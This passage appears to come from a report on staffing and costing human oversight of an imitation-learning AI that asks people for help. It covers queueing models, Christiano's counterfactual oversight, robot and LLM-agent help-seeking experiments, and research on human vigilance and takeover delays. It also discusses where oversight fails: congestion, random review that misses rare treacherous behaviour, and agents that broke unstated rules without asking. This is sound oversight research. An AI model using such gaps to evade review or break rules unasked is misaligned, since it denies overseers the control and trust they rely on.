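These calculations assume a particular spread of answer times, which the imitator's questions may not fit. *Queue & AI* (2026), which models an organisation where people check AI drafts, expresses the mean wait in a single queue as the product of three factors: the average time per task, a congestion factor ρ/(1 − ρ), and a variability factor (1 + v)/2, where v is the variance of the task times divided by the square of their average. For the lone demonstrator in the example above, v is 1. Suppose instead that 99 questions in 100 take her half a minute and the last takes 50 minutes. The average is still about one minute and she is still busy about half the time, but the mean wait rises from one minute to more than twelve. An imitator that has already learned the easy cases might well produce this mix of questions.

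Whether a wait matters depends on the action. In *SARC*, a design for controlling software agents, Besanson (2026) applies the Erlang formula to the cases an agent refers to a human. Each action has a reversibility window, the time within which somebody can undo it without the cost rising. If the expected wait is longer than the window, referring the case to a human is pointless, and the firm must hire more people, change which cases the agent refers, or forbid the action. The firm therefore has to set the rule for asking and the number of staff together. For the asking imitator, these are α and the rota.

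Comparing the average wait with the window is too lenient a test. With a two-minute window, the lone, half-busy demonstrator passes because her mean wait is one minute, but 37% of her answers arrive late once the time she spends on them is included. With ten people sharing the work, 14% still arrive late, nearly all because some answers take more than two minutes to think through, and adding staff doesn't shorten that time.

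If nobody answers in time, Besanson requires the system to treat the action as refused. In one example, a purchasing agent needs a manager's approval to place an order of €50,000 or more, and the order lapses if no answer comes within 600 seconds. This default works well for purchase orders but poorly for a car in the middle of a junction.

### When everybody asks at once

Suppose an unusual event triples requests to the ten-person pool. Fifteen questions now arrive each minute and the staff can answer ten, so the backlog grows by five a minute. The Erlang formula no longer applies, because ρ is above one. After an hour, 300 questions are waiting, and a new question will wait about half an hour. If requests then return to normal, the pool needs roughly another hour to catch up.

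The ten people did so well earlier because clients' questions arrived independently of one another. But copies of one imitator have the same models with the same gaps, so a transport strike or a new law will puzzle all of them on the same morning, much as a 2025 blackout stranded many of Waymo's driverless taxis at once. Sharing staff among a thousand customers saves the most money in ordinary weeks, but those customers will compete for the same few people when they all need an answer at once.

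Wang and Rachev include a version of this in their model. Their machine sometimes enters periods in which it makes more errors, so more cases need a human just when the team is under most strain. They prove that if the cases humans must handle, averaged over good and bad periods, exceed the team's capacity, either the queue grows without end or the system breaks its own safety rule. But a long queue can form even when the average load is well below capacity. Suppose a team can answer ten cases a minute, and receives two a minute for 90% of the time and thirty a minute for the other 10%. Its average load is only 4.8 cases a minute, but an hour-long bad period leaves 1,200 cases waiting.

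Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2025) show in *How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* that requests arriving in large batches can face delays even when the staff are mostly idle. For example, if ten people get fifty questions at once every ten minutes, they are still busy half the time, but forty of the questions have to queue and the mean wait rises from 0.4 seconds to more than a minute and a half.

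The 2019 version of that work dealt with remote support for driverless cars, where a car in difficulty simulates many possible futures and sends them as a batch to many operators at once. Doubling the number of such incidents requires less than twice the staff, but doubling the batch size requires exactly twice the staff. A manager who treats batches as ordinary traffic at a higher rate will always hire too few people. So knowing the asking imitator's average query rate, which the theorem about questions limits, is not enough to plan a rota.

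Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who had argued with Cohen about the number of questions, raised the most general form of the problem in the same 2021 thread. He asked whether it is safe for a system to wait and defer, or whether all the aligned systems might "block simultaneously". One stalled booking program is a nuisance, but if most of an economy runs on systems that stop when uncertain, a shock that makes them all uncertain could stop deliveries, payments and repairs together, with far too few people to answer the systems' questions.

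Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the thread, had sketched an algorithm that needs few questions. She listed among its assumptions that asking the user can never make a safe course of action unsafe, and added that this "can and should be questioned". She replied to Christiano that people need not begin with trillions of supervised robots. They could begin with a single AI project to work out how to organise the world, and leave the problem of simultaneous failures to it. A single project would have nobody to compete with for answers, but this does not help a firm that wants to sell a thousand copies of an imitator next year. Neither Kosoy nor Christiano estimated how likely simultaneous failures are.

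### Can a pool stand in for one demonstrator?

Cohen's theorems compare the imitator with a single demonstrator, but the costing so far has treated staff as interchangeable. Even the single round-the-clock seat needs five people, and if they take turns answering questions, the imitator learns to copy a mixture of all five.

The mathematics allows a pool of demonstrators, since a demonstrator may choose at random and a model of her can describe a group as easily as a person. But the imitator then learns a mixture of the pool's behavior, which may suit no one. Suppose one agent always books starred restaurants for a certain client and a colleague never does. The imitator will book them half the time, which matches neither agent, and a fussy client will leave. Dangerous actions are averaged in the same way. If one person in ten would do something reckless in 1% of cases and the others never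 would, the pool does it in 0.1% of cases, and the imitator may do so as well.

Mixing can also cause harm that no member would cause alone. In the 2021 thread, Kosoy pointed out that a sequence of actions can be dangerous even if each action comes from a different harmless hypothesis. She was writing about the candidate models, but the same is true of people. One driver would safely pass an obstacle on the left, and another would safely pass it on the right. A car that follows the first driver for a second and then the second driver may hit the obstacle.

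A pool may also require more questions, because a model of ten different people takes more bits to write down than a model of one. If each person's correct model has a prior weight of one in a thousand and the descriptions have nothing in common, the pair has a prior weight of one in a million. Adding a second person could therefore multiply the number of questions by a thousand in the worst case, though with ordinary answers the number would double.

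The proofs still hold if demonstrators work a fixed rota, because the imitator can learn that mornings are different from evenings. Pooling demonstrators saves time by sending each question to whoever is free, but who is free depends on how many questions came just before. The pool's choices then depend on when the imitator asked, which strictly speaking breaks the fairness condition.

All of these problems shrink if the members would give nearly the same answers. A firm can use training and written rules to make their answers more alike, and that might be enough for purchase orders. It is harder for work that relies on intuition, like the travel agent's.

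### Asking once in 100,000 decisions

Christiano had earlier proposed a way to avoid most of the standby cost. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, he adds a fourth arrangement to three familiar ones, in which a system runs by itself, does what a human tells it, or acts while a human watches and can override it. In the fourth, whenever the system needs a human's judgement, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a probability of, say, 0.001%, and sends the case to a person only on heads. Either way, it predicts what the person would say if consulted and acts on the prediction.

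He argues for this because human time is expensive and human answers are slow. The system never waits for the real answer, so the person can give it hours or days later. She can think longer and make fewer mistakes, and one person can oversee many machines. Christiano suggests that a group, even a democracy, could take her place. The Future of Life Institute's *Counterfactual Human Oversight* (2023), the record of a $50,000 grant to Christiano for work on the idea, similarly states that human control of each decision becomes "increasingly limiting and expensive" as AI improves.

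The effect on the budget is large. A system that makes a million decisions a day would send about ten cases to a human. At half an hour each, they take five hours and cost $250 at the earlier wage. She can do them whenever she likes, so the firm pays for her answers and for almost no waiting. Clients also avoid the unfairness that delay causes in the asking design, because the system replies at the same speed whether or not it has consulted anyone.

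Christiano gives two reasons for not reducing the probability to zero:

- The person has to stay in practice, since somebody who steps in once a century may have forgotten what the job is. He calls this a very weak requirement, because it applies to the person and not to each machine. She could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines and carefully review a few decisions a day, or even a month.
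- The predictor needs data. A sophisticated one could manage with few direct answers, much as anyone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can tell that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak one may need regular answers, though many similar systems can share them.

Random selection has another advantage, which he explains in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict the coin, a human might review any decision, so the cases it learns from can't differ noticeably from the cases it acts on, and a system that behaves well on the first must also behave well on the second.

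That guarantee covers only typical behaviour, which is the scheme's biggest disadvantage compared with asking whenever uncertain. In the earlier example, two models disagree once in 10,000 decisions. The asking imitator will almost always consult the demonstrator at the first disagreement. With the coin, about 100,000 disagreements will pass on average before a human sees one. If the program gives the two models equal weight and follows each half the time, it will have taken the wrong action about 50,000 times by then. Even when the coin picks a disagreement, the program acts on its own prediction before the human's answer arrives.

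In *Active learning for opaque predictors*, Christiano worries that a system could keep making bad predictions in situations that humans rarely review, and that a few bad predictions might be catastrophic. He wants human feedback to go to the cases where it is most informative, and asks how a system could find them. The asking imitator looks for cases where its models disagree, but this works only if it can run all of them.

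In his essay on the counterfactual loop, much depends on the quality of the predictor. With a strong one, he argues, the scheme could be better than a real human in the loop, because it predicts what she would say after long thought instead of in a hurry. He proposes testing this for some kinds of decision by recording the circumstances, letting people deliberate at length afterwards, and checking whether the machine or a human deciding on the spot came closer to their conclusion. Passing such a test would show that the machine is the better judge of ordinary cases. It would be little evidence about a model that behaves differently only on one special occasion, unless that occasion was among the cases tested.

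A firm could use both methods, sending the demonstrator random cases to review when convenient and urgent questions whenever the models disagree. The urgent questions could come at any hour, so the firm would still pay $437,000 a year for the seat.

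## Machine-learning experiments: robots and software agents that ask for help

Engineers have spent a decade building robots, and more recently office software, that call for help when a signal suggests trouble. Computing that signal takes much less computation than computing the one the asking imitator uses. In most of these experiments, the helper is a program that answers instantly and costs nothing to keep on call. The results show how often a learner asks for help and how much the answers improve its work, but much less about the person who would have to answer.

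### Asking when the predicted error is large

The early work builds on DAgger, a method in which the learner acts and an expert supplies the right action for every situation the learner reaches. Supplying all those actions would exhaust a human expert. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, proposed SafeDAgger, which adds a second neural network to the one that drives. The expert takes over when the second network predicts that the first one's steering will differ from the expert's by more than a threshold.

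The SafeDAgger experiments used a car-racing simulator and an expert program that had access to the positions and speeds of the cars. A network trained only on recordings drove poorly alone but perfectly with this expert on call. The expert drove 7.11% of the time on empty roads and 10.81% in traffic, and its share of the driving fell as training went on.

A person could not have done that job, because the simulator needs 30 decisions a second. Even 7.11% of them is about 128 a minute, and the program took over each time without delay. Zhang and Cho also trained a version that predicts trouble one second ahead, which they think makes the method realistic, but one second is still very little warning for a demonstrator who is busy with something else.

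### Why ten questions can cost less than five

When the predicted error hovers around a single threshold, the system may call the person, dismiss her and call her again moments later. *LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) used two thresholds to prevent this. The robot calls for help when the predicted error passes the higher threshold, and the person keeps control until the robot's proposed actions differ from hers by less than the lower threshold. With two thresholds, she usually makes more decisions but is interrupted less often.

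They measure her burden as

burden = L × switches + human actions,

where L is the time that one switch takes, measured in actions. Taking control and handing it back each count as a switch. They compared the two rules on a real robot arm that had to smooth a crumpled cloth, line it up and fold it into a triangle, with a real person on call. Each rule had ten attempts. A robot that never asked failed all ten.

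| Rule for asking | Successes | Switches | Human actions | Burden if L = 1 | Burden if L = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger (one threshold) | 2 of 10 | 53 | 34 | 87 | 564 |
| LazyDAgger (two thresholds) | 8 of 10 | 21 | 43 | 64 | 253 |

If only human actions count, SafeDAgger's rule looks less burdensome. The two burdens are equal when 53L + 34 = 21L + 43, or L = 0.28, so LazyDAgger has the lower burden whenever a switch takes longer than about a quarter of an action. A switch takes far longer than that if the person has to put down other work and walk over to the robot. The break-even point depends on the task, and in two simulated walking tasks it was 4.3 and 7.6 actions.

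The theorem about the asking imitator's questions applies equally whether ten questions come in a row or on separate days. A designer could let the demonstrator keep control for several steps after each question, as in LazyDAgger. The imitator would still never take an action with a higher probability than its kept models allow, so this should preserve the protection but require more answers from the demonstrator.

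### A budget for the person's time

A follow-up, *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021), lets the user set a budget, the share of steps at which the robot may call for help. The robot calls if several networks output very different actions, or if another network estimates that failure is likely even though the situation is familiar. The software uses past data to set the thresholds for disagreement and risk of failure so that calls match the budget.

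This budget covers only interruptions, and the total human time can be much larger. In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the budget was 1%, and the two triggers together fired on about 1.9% of steps. The person kept control for a while each time, and made 42% of all moves in successful training attempts.

After training, the robot succeeded in 73 of 100 attempts alone and in all 20 attempts in which it could ask a person for help when in doubt. The person made about a fifth of the moves in those 20 attempts. The robot also succeeded in all 20 attempts of a comparison run in which a person watched constantly and stepped in at will, so asking when in doubt worked as well as constant supervision on this task.

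The same paper includes one of the few studies with several real people. Ten participants each looked after three simulated robots and played a card-matching game whenever no robot needed help. In a session of 350 steps, ThriftyDAgger interrupted them 7.9 times on average, and they found 33 pairs of cards while the robots finished 9.2 tasks. SafeDAgger interrupted them 22.1 times, and they found 17.7 pairs while the robots finished 3.0 tasks. But even with ThriftyDAgger, participants spent 179 of the 350 steps controlling a robot, so we can learn little from this study about someone who waits all day for one question.

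Hoque and colleagues suggest that an operator could lower the budget at night, when fewer people are available. This resembles the congestion shedding in Wang and Rachev's cost model, because the robot would ask for help less often without having become any safer.

*Fleet-DAgger* (Hoque, Chen and colleagues, 2022) examines which robots should get help first when many share a few supervisors. The researchers simulated 100 robots and ten supervisors, using programs in place of human supervisors. Their best rule sends help first to robots that have broken down, then to uncertain ones, then to those at risk of breaking down. It achieved up to 8.8 times as much successful work per unit of supervisor time as the rules they compared it with. In a later test with four real robot arms and two people helping over the internet, its advantage was small.

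### When the robot's doubt is a poor guide

That margin was small partly because people are less predictable than programs. The arms had to push a block to a target, with four possible pushes at each step. People chose arbitrarily between equally good pushes, so a robot could be very uncertain about the next push without needing help.

A single network's spread of probabilities doesn't distinguish a person who has no preference from one whose preference the network hasn't learned. The formal imitator avoids this confusion by checking whether the models it has kept agree. If they all give each of two pushes a probability of 50%, they agree, so it acts without asking for help.

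Newer robots often run on vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and a spoken or written instruction into movements, encoded as a series of small units called tokens. *INSIGHT* (2025) uses the network's uncertainty about each token to decide when a robot should request help. Detectors that track this uncertainty over time worked well and were most reliable when trained on detailed labels. People have to produce those labels, so some of the human work moves from deployment to training. *INSIGHT* also tested conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold with a guaranteed error rate as long as new cases resemble old ones. It was useful mainly as a baseline, because a robot's successive actions don't fit the method well.

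*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a real robot that can ask a person a clarifying question, and that asks the person to take the controls only if none of its candidate actions would achieve the task. The paper measures human effort as the share of steps that involve the person, and counts a question as one step because answering is easier than steering. That is reasonable if the person is already at the desk, but someone in another room would have to walk over for either request.

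Published intervention rates usually don't distinguish a few long interventions from many short ones. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a review of robot manipulation, defines the rate as the average share of time steps with an active intervention, so one intervention of ten steps and ten interventions of one step give the same figure. The review also warns that the results are highly sensitive to the choice of threshold, so a low rate may only mean that the designers set the threshold high.

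*UniIntervene* (2026) trains a module to decide when a robot is stuck and supply the correction, so that people intervene less often during training. This saves wages, but the module may miss the same problems as the robot's control program.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a broader test in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. They trained programs, called novices, on one set of mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks, then tested them on unfamiliar versions with an expert on call. The expert was another program, which the novice had never worked with before the test. At every step, either the novice or the expert acted.

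Danesh and colleagues compared 23 ways for a novice to decide when to yield to an expert, across 19 environments. The baselines were always yielding, never yielding and tossing a coin. Each method's score was the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert took, averaged over a range of penalties. At the highest penalty, a novice that always yielded scored about zero. No method was best in more than three environments. Yielding at random, at a rate tuned beforehand, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Because the score combines reward and penalties, it doesn't show how often each method yielded.

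Danesh and colleagues also trained deciders with full access to the expert and the test tasks, which no real novice would have, to see how much better the timing could be. This brought large improvements in 10 of the 19 environments. In 15 environments, these deciders did better when they could see the situation itself than when they had only the novice's internal signals. The researchers infer that a program trained only to work alone does not develop useful information about its own uncertainty. If that holds more widely, such a program would ask a demonstrator on call many needless questions and fail to ask some important ones.

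### Software agents that can ask the user

Language-model agents can ask questions in words, and researchers have begun to measure when they do. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took tasks that agents could usually do, or at least get well into, and removed information from the instructions, such as which file to use. The agents had a tool for asking the user, played by another language model that knew the missing information and answered only questions about it.

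The table shows some of the results for two sets of tasks. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds. The last column gives the score with complete instructions, which is the closest approximation to the score of an agent that asks about everything.

| Agent and tasks | Attempts with a question | Success without asking | Success when able to ask | Success with complete instructions |
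|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, using online tools | 97% | 42% | 74% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, using online tools | 73% | 47% | 78% | 100% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, using online tools | 50% | 44% | 65% | 93% |
| GPT-5.2, repairing code | 81% | 69% | 91% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, repairing code | 11% | 79% | 79% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, repairing code | 0% | 73% | 72% | 87% |

(For code repair, the last column covers a slightly different mix of tasks, which is how 91% can exceed 88%.)

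Asking questions helped a great deal with the online tools, but asking more did not reliably lead to more success. GPT-5.2, which asks whenever the answer might matter, asked about 1.7 questions per attempt and gained 32 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 31 points with about 0.8 questions per attempt, so an employer who pays for answers would prefer it.

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt described the user. When it described the user as in a live session and waiting to answer, Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts, and its average progress on the tasks rose by 25.6 points. When it described the user as a busy executive, the model asked 124 questions and its average progress rose by 16.7 points. The additional 142 questions therefore added about half as much progress per question, on average, as the first 124.

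So a developer can halve the number of questions by changing a few sentences, without teaching the agent anything. Raising α would have much the same effect on the asking imitator. A falling query rate is therefore evidence of learning only if the settings have stayed the same.

The rates also vary between experiments. In LHAW's tests in a simulated software company, GPT-5.2 asked in 87% of attempts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 79% and Gemini 3 Flash in 32%. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) ran the same three models on incomplete tasks from the same simulated company, and they asked in 52%, 23% and 0% of sessions, respectively. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came 43% and 50% of the way through the work on average. By then the person has to catch up on about half the work, and the agent may have to redo some of it.

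Asking everything at the start avoids this. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), an agent sends a simulated user all its questions in one message before it begins a programming task. CLARITI, a model trained to choose its questions, matched GPT-5's success rate of 36.8% while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. Both models interrupt the user once, so CLARITI reduces only the work of answering. Beyond a certain number, additional questions often failed to raise the success rate or even lowered it, because the answers added irrelevant material to the agent's instructions. The asking imitator can't ask all its questions at the start, because most of them concern situations that have not arisen yet.

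*AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 48 tasks. Each task had a complete version and six others that left out or blurred the goal, the context or the restrictions. Every model ran in four harnesses (the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions), for 20,160 runs in total. On the incomplete versions, agents asked for clarification in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in three of the harnesses and in 26.6% in the fourth. The asking rate depended more on the harness than on the model.

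Nobody answered these requests. Huang and colleagues estimated the benefit of an answer by substituting the same agent's results on the complete version of the task. When the goal was missing, answers would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6%, compared with 76.5% for complete instructions. When the restrictions were missing, answers would have raised it only from 0% to 3.2%.

The second case is more worrying for safety. When the instructions left out the restrictions, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions, and in every run they finished, they broke a rule they hadn't been told. They could have asked what was off limits, but they rarely did. An agent that doesn't know the goal soon gets stuck and has a reason to ask, but one that doesn't know a rule can carry on. A demonstrator on call would have been no use in most of those runs,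 because the agent would not have called her.

### Honest mistakes, tireless helpers and fresh starts

None of the signals in these experiments comes with a guarantee like the asking imitator's. SafeDAgger's second network can misjudge the first, and in the cloth-folding trials both of LazyDAgger's failures happened because the robot didn't ask for help when it should have. These mistakes were not deliberate, and a signal that catches most mistakes of this kind might still miss a treacherous model.

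Most of the helpers were also better than real ones. The simulated users in LHAW are always available, and Pu and colleagues leave the price of the user's time to future work. In *Fleet-DAgger*, Hoque and colleagues assume that supervisors understand each robot's situation perfectly and move between robots without delay. Danesh and colleagues acknowledge that their programmed experts may lack human variability and biases, and that real fees would change with time and context.

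Finally, failure has little consequence in these tests. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that the robot experiments they reviewed, including SafeDAgger and LazyDAgger, all use environments that restart. The later benchmarks also give each attempt a fresh copy of the task. LHAW's success rates count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts works, but a travel agency whose clients leave after one bad restaurant needs every attempt to work. AM-Bench measured both standards without giving the agents any answers. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, which had the highest average success on the incomplete tasks, succeeded at least once in three runs in 39.9% of cases and all three times in 11.0%.

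## Laboratory studies of people: attention, fatigue and delay within a working day

People get tired and bored, and someone who has been busy with something else needs time to work out what is going on. The programs that played the expert in most of the machine-learning experiments had none of these problems. Psychologists have studied these human limits for almost eighty years, mostly in people who watch for rare signals. The demonstrator doesn't have to watch for anything, so the studies closest to her job are of people who respond to an alarm or a phone call.

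### Two hours in front of a clock

During the Second World War, British radar observers on patrol aircraft missed more and more German submarines as a flight went on, although they were well trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why. He built a laboratory version of the job, which Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) describe in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. A pointer like a clock hand moved in regular jumps against a plain white background, and the observer had to report occasional double jumps. Each session lasted two hours.

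According to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the watch. Later studies with many other tasks found that the decline is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of it occurs in the first 15 minutes.

Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of research, reports that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or remove it, as could telling observers how well they were doing. Urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. In another early experiment, a 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline.

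### Tired, bored or harder to convince

Psychologists disagree about what causes the decline. Overload theories hold that close watching uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers. Hemmerich and colleagues cite studies that support this view, in which harder tasks and lost sleep made the decline worse. Underload theories hold that monotony lets the mind wander. This fits other studies, in which people reported more stray thoughts as time passed and did better when the task was more varied. One experiment found a marked decline under both light and heavy mental loads but none under a moderate load, though this result doesn't always replicate.

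A third possibility is that people see the signals as well as before but want more evidence before they say "yes". Signal detection theory separates the two. Let H be the share of signals that the observer reports, and F the share of non-signals that she reports by mistake. The function z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Then

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F), and threshold = −½ × (z(H) + z(F)).

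An observer who reports 80% of signals and 5% of non-signals has a sensitivity of about 2.5. If she only starts to require stronger evidence before reporting a signal, she might report 60% of signals and 1.3% of non-signals, and her sensitivity would still be about 2.5.

Klein and Feltmate describe how opinion has shifted. Most studies up to the 1970s found a rising threshold, with a loss of sensitivity only in certain tasks, such as fast ones in which the observer compares each item with a remembered standard. A 1995 meta-analysis of 42 studies then found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Critics replied that many modern tasks are so easy that people make almost no false reports. Because F can barely fall in these tasks, a higher threshold lowers only H, and the formula shows a loss of sensitivity that never happened. Studies using a newer method,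 which fits a curve to people's answers at different signal strengths, have repeatedly found a higher threshold and more lapses of attention, but not always a loss of sensitivity.

The cause matters to an employer because rest should help someone who is exhausted, but someone whose threshold has risen needs a reason to expect more signals.

One critic, Hancock, argues that the decline is largely a product of laboratories that force people to watch something dull. Hemmerich and colleagues agree that motivation matters, and they cite a study of mammogram reading that found no loss of sensitivity over time. But they also cite evidence that drivers of automated cars detect fewer critical events as a drive goes on, even in realistic conditions. A similar decline appears in coding sessions in which people approve a software agent's proposals.

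### Rare items in plain view

People miss rare things even when they are fresh and can look for as long as they like. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes a 2005 experiment in which Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search images for a target. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this increase in misses the low-prevalence effect.

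Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In a study described in *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, specialists missed 12% of cancers when cancers were common in the set of images, and 30% of the same cancers when they were as rare as in ordinary clinical work. Mitroff and Biggs studied still rarer targets in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, using millions of searches from a baggage-screening game. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rare and common items were different objects, so some of the rarest may also have been harder to recognise.

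The effect is partly sensible. Suppose a screener sees a blurred shape that is ten times as likely in a bag with a weapon as in a bag without one. If half of all bags contain weapons, this bag has a 91% chance of containing one. If one in a hundred does, the chance is 9%, and "no weapon" is usually the right answer. It is still a bad answer if missing a weapon does far more harm than a needless search.

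*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity did not change reliably. Smaller studies found bigger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Professional searchers did not differ reliably from novices.

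The shift was larger when experimenters told people after every image whether they had been right. The feedback was nearly always that there had been nothing to find, which presumably strengthened the habit of saying "no". In recent experiments on spotting road hazards and identifying cancerous blood cells, the effect appeared only when people received such feedback.

### What an explicit query changes

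Most of the classic vigilance problem disappears because a query alerts the demonstrator. A query can also stay on the screen until she answers it, whereas Mackworth's double jump lasted only a moment. Klein and Feltmate quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent's 1971 conclusion that people don't detect fewer signals over time when the signals stay in view.

That leaves slower responses. Hemmerich and colleagues distinguish the ability to pick out a rare signal from the ability to react quickly to one that always requires a reaction. In a common test of the second ability, a counter appears at irregular intervals and the person has to stop it by pressing a key. Reactions become slower and more variable as the test goes on. But researchers typically count a reaction as a lapse once it takes half a second, a delay that would matter when driving but that no client of the travel agency would notice.

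The low-prevalence effect is a greater threat. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, experts doing screening work miss rare targets even though each image stays in view until they move on. A demonstrator might likewise open every query promptly and still overlook an unusual detail. If nearly all the queries she gets about a client have the same answer, and one message in a thousand mentions a guest with a severe food allergy, she could easily give the usual answer out of habit.

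The share of unusual cases among the questions she is asked depends on how well the imitator has learned the ordinary ones. In the following example, one decision in 10,000 is unusual, and the imitator asks her about every unusual decision.

| Share of ordinary decisions that also lead to a question | Questions per million decisions | Share of questions that are unusual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 10,100 | 1% |
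| 1 in 1,000 | about 1,100 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 200 | 50% |

If the laboratory results carry over, the demonstrator is most likely to miss an unusual case when she answers 10,000 mostly routine questions, as in the first row. By the last row she answers far fewer questions, but half of them are unusual. A falling query rate could therefore make her read each question more carefully, even though it leaves her less practised.

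It may also help that the imitator's requests are frequent at first. The National Academies describe several experiments in which people who started with frequent signals later did better than people who started with rare ones, regardless of the later frequency. These experiments didn't last for years, however, and a demonstrator may lose the skill itself over months.

### Taking the wheel

Studies of partly automated cars more closely resemble the situation of a demonstrator being called to take over. The car drives itself while the driver reads or watches a video. When the car reaches the limit of what it can handle, it sounds an alarm, and the driver has a fixed time, called the time budget, to take over.

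*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles and defines takeover time as the time from the alarm to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. Takeover time averaged 2.72 seconds in one collection of 520 results from the literature, but the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The average was 1.14 seconds in 1,143 cases reported by four car manufacturers, though those drivers may have been test drivers who were already watching the road. The times are also skewed, so many drivers take much longer than the average.

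Drivers can act before they have the situation under control. In *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, drivers with nothing else to do put their hands on the wheel after about 1.3 seconds and returned the car to a safe position after about 4.2. Drivers who had been doing something else took 1.9 to 2.6 seconds to reach the wheel. Those who had been watching videos took 4.7 seconds to return the car to a safe position, and those who had been reading news took 5.0.

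In *Driver Take-Over Behaviour Study Based on Gaze Focalization and Vehicle Data*, 20 people in a simulator were ready to drive about 4.5 seconds after the handover began, and those who had been using their phones were the least aware of the traffic. *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026) gave drivers five seconds' warning and timed them until they pressed a "takeover" button, which a driver can do without understanding the road ahead.

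Many experiments give drivers seven seconds' warning before they must take over. Liang and colleagues cite research in which drivers given that long still had a poor grasp of the situation, and other studies recommend 5 to 15 seconds. On average, the recommended warnings leave six seconds to spare after a typical takeover time of 2.65 seconds. A much longer warning can do harm, because drivers may mistake an early alarm for a false one and ignore it.

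These takeover times are probably a lower limit for a demonstrator. A driver is already in the seat, can see the road and may only need to brake, whereas the demonstrator may be in another room and has to read a client's history before she can choose. If she helps a car from a distance, the network adds a delay. No takeover study shows how many minutes she would need, but the results vary widely. If the firm allows only the average answering time, many of her answers will come too late, and she will be tempted to guess on the difficult ones.

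### Answering from bed

The cheapest way to cover the night is to pay a demonstrator to sleep at home near a phone. In the earlier costing, a demonstrator reachable at home within ten minutes cost a fifth as much as a staffed seat. But according to *Exercising Caution Upon Waking*, sleep inertia, the grogginess just after waking, impairs memory, logical reasoning and decisions. It usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to clear, though some studies have found effects for up to two hours. A demonstrator who answers within ten minutes of waking would therefore still be impaired.

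Santhi, Groeger and colleagues (2013), in *Morning Sleep Inertia in Alertness and Performance*, tested 11 people from the moment they woke and found that alertness, attention, working memory and mental arithmetic were all worse at first. *A preliminary framework for managing sleep inertia in occupational settings* (2023) reports that the effects are worse after too little sleep and on waking from deep sleep or at the low point of the body's daily cycle, typically between three and five in the morning. People may also differ in how badly waking affects them. Lundholm, Honn and colleagues (2021), in *Trait Interindividual Differences in the Magnitude of Subjective Sleepiness from Sleep Inertia*, studied this by keeping 20 healthy young adults awake for 36 hours on three separate occasions. If the differences are stable, an employer could choose night staff who are less affected.

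Car designers have begun to consider the same problem. In the simulator used for *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), the seat reclined and a voice told the driver whether sleeping was allowed. To hand over control, the car raised the seat, sounded an alarm and gave the driver 30 seconds to take over. Sleep inertia takes far longer than that to clear, but the car stopped when the time ran out, so it did not depend entirely on a sleepy person. An imitator that cannot stop safely would lack this protection.

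Being on call can also disturb people's sleep on nights when nobody calls. *The Impact of on-Call Work for Partners' Sleep* reports that 17% to 25% of the workforce in Australia, the United States and Europe has some on-call duty. These workers can sleep badly because they don't know whether a call will come or what it will require, and because they worry about missing it. *On-call work and health*, a review, describes a study in which 198 American train engineers kept activity logs for 14 days and had more trouble falling asleep and staying asleep when they were on call. So even if the imitator asks only one question a month, the demonstrator may sleep badly on the other nights too and be more tired when the question comes.

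A cold start also breaks the fairness condition in the proofs. If the demonstrator had made all the earlier choices herself, she would be awake and would remember the client. Because the imitator made them, she is half asleep or has to learn the case from a file, and she may choose differently. The imitator then learns to copy the choices she makes in that state instead of those she would make as the alert expert the firm meant it to copy.

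### What the remedies cost

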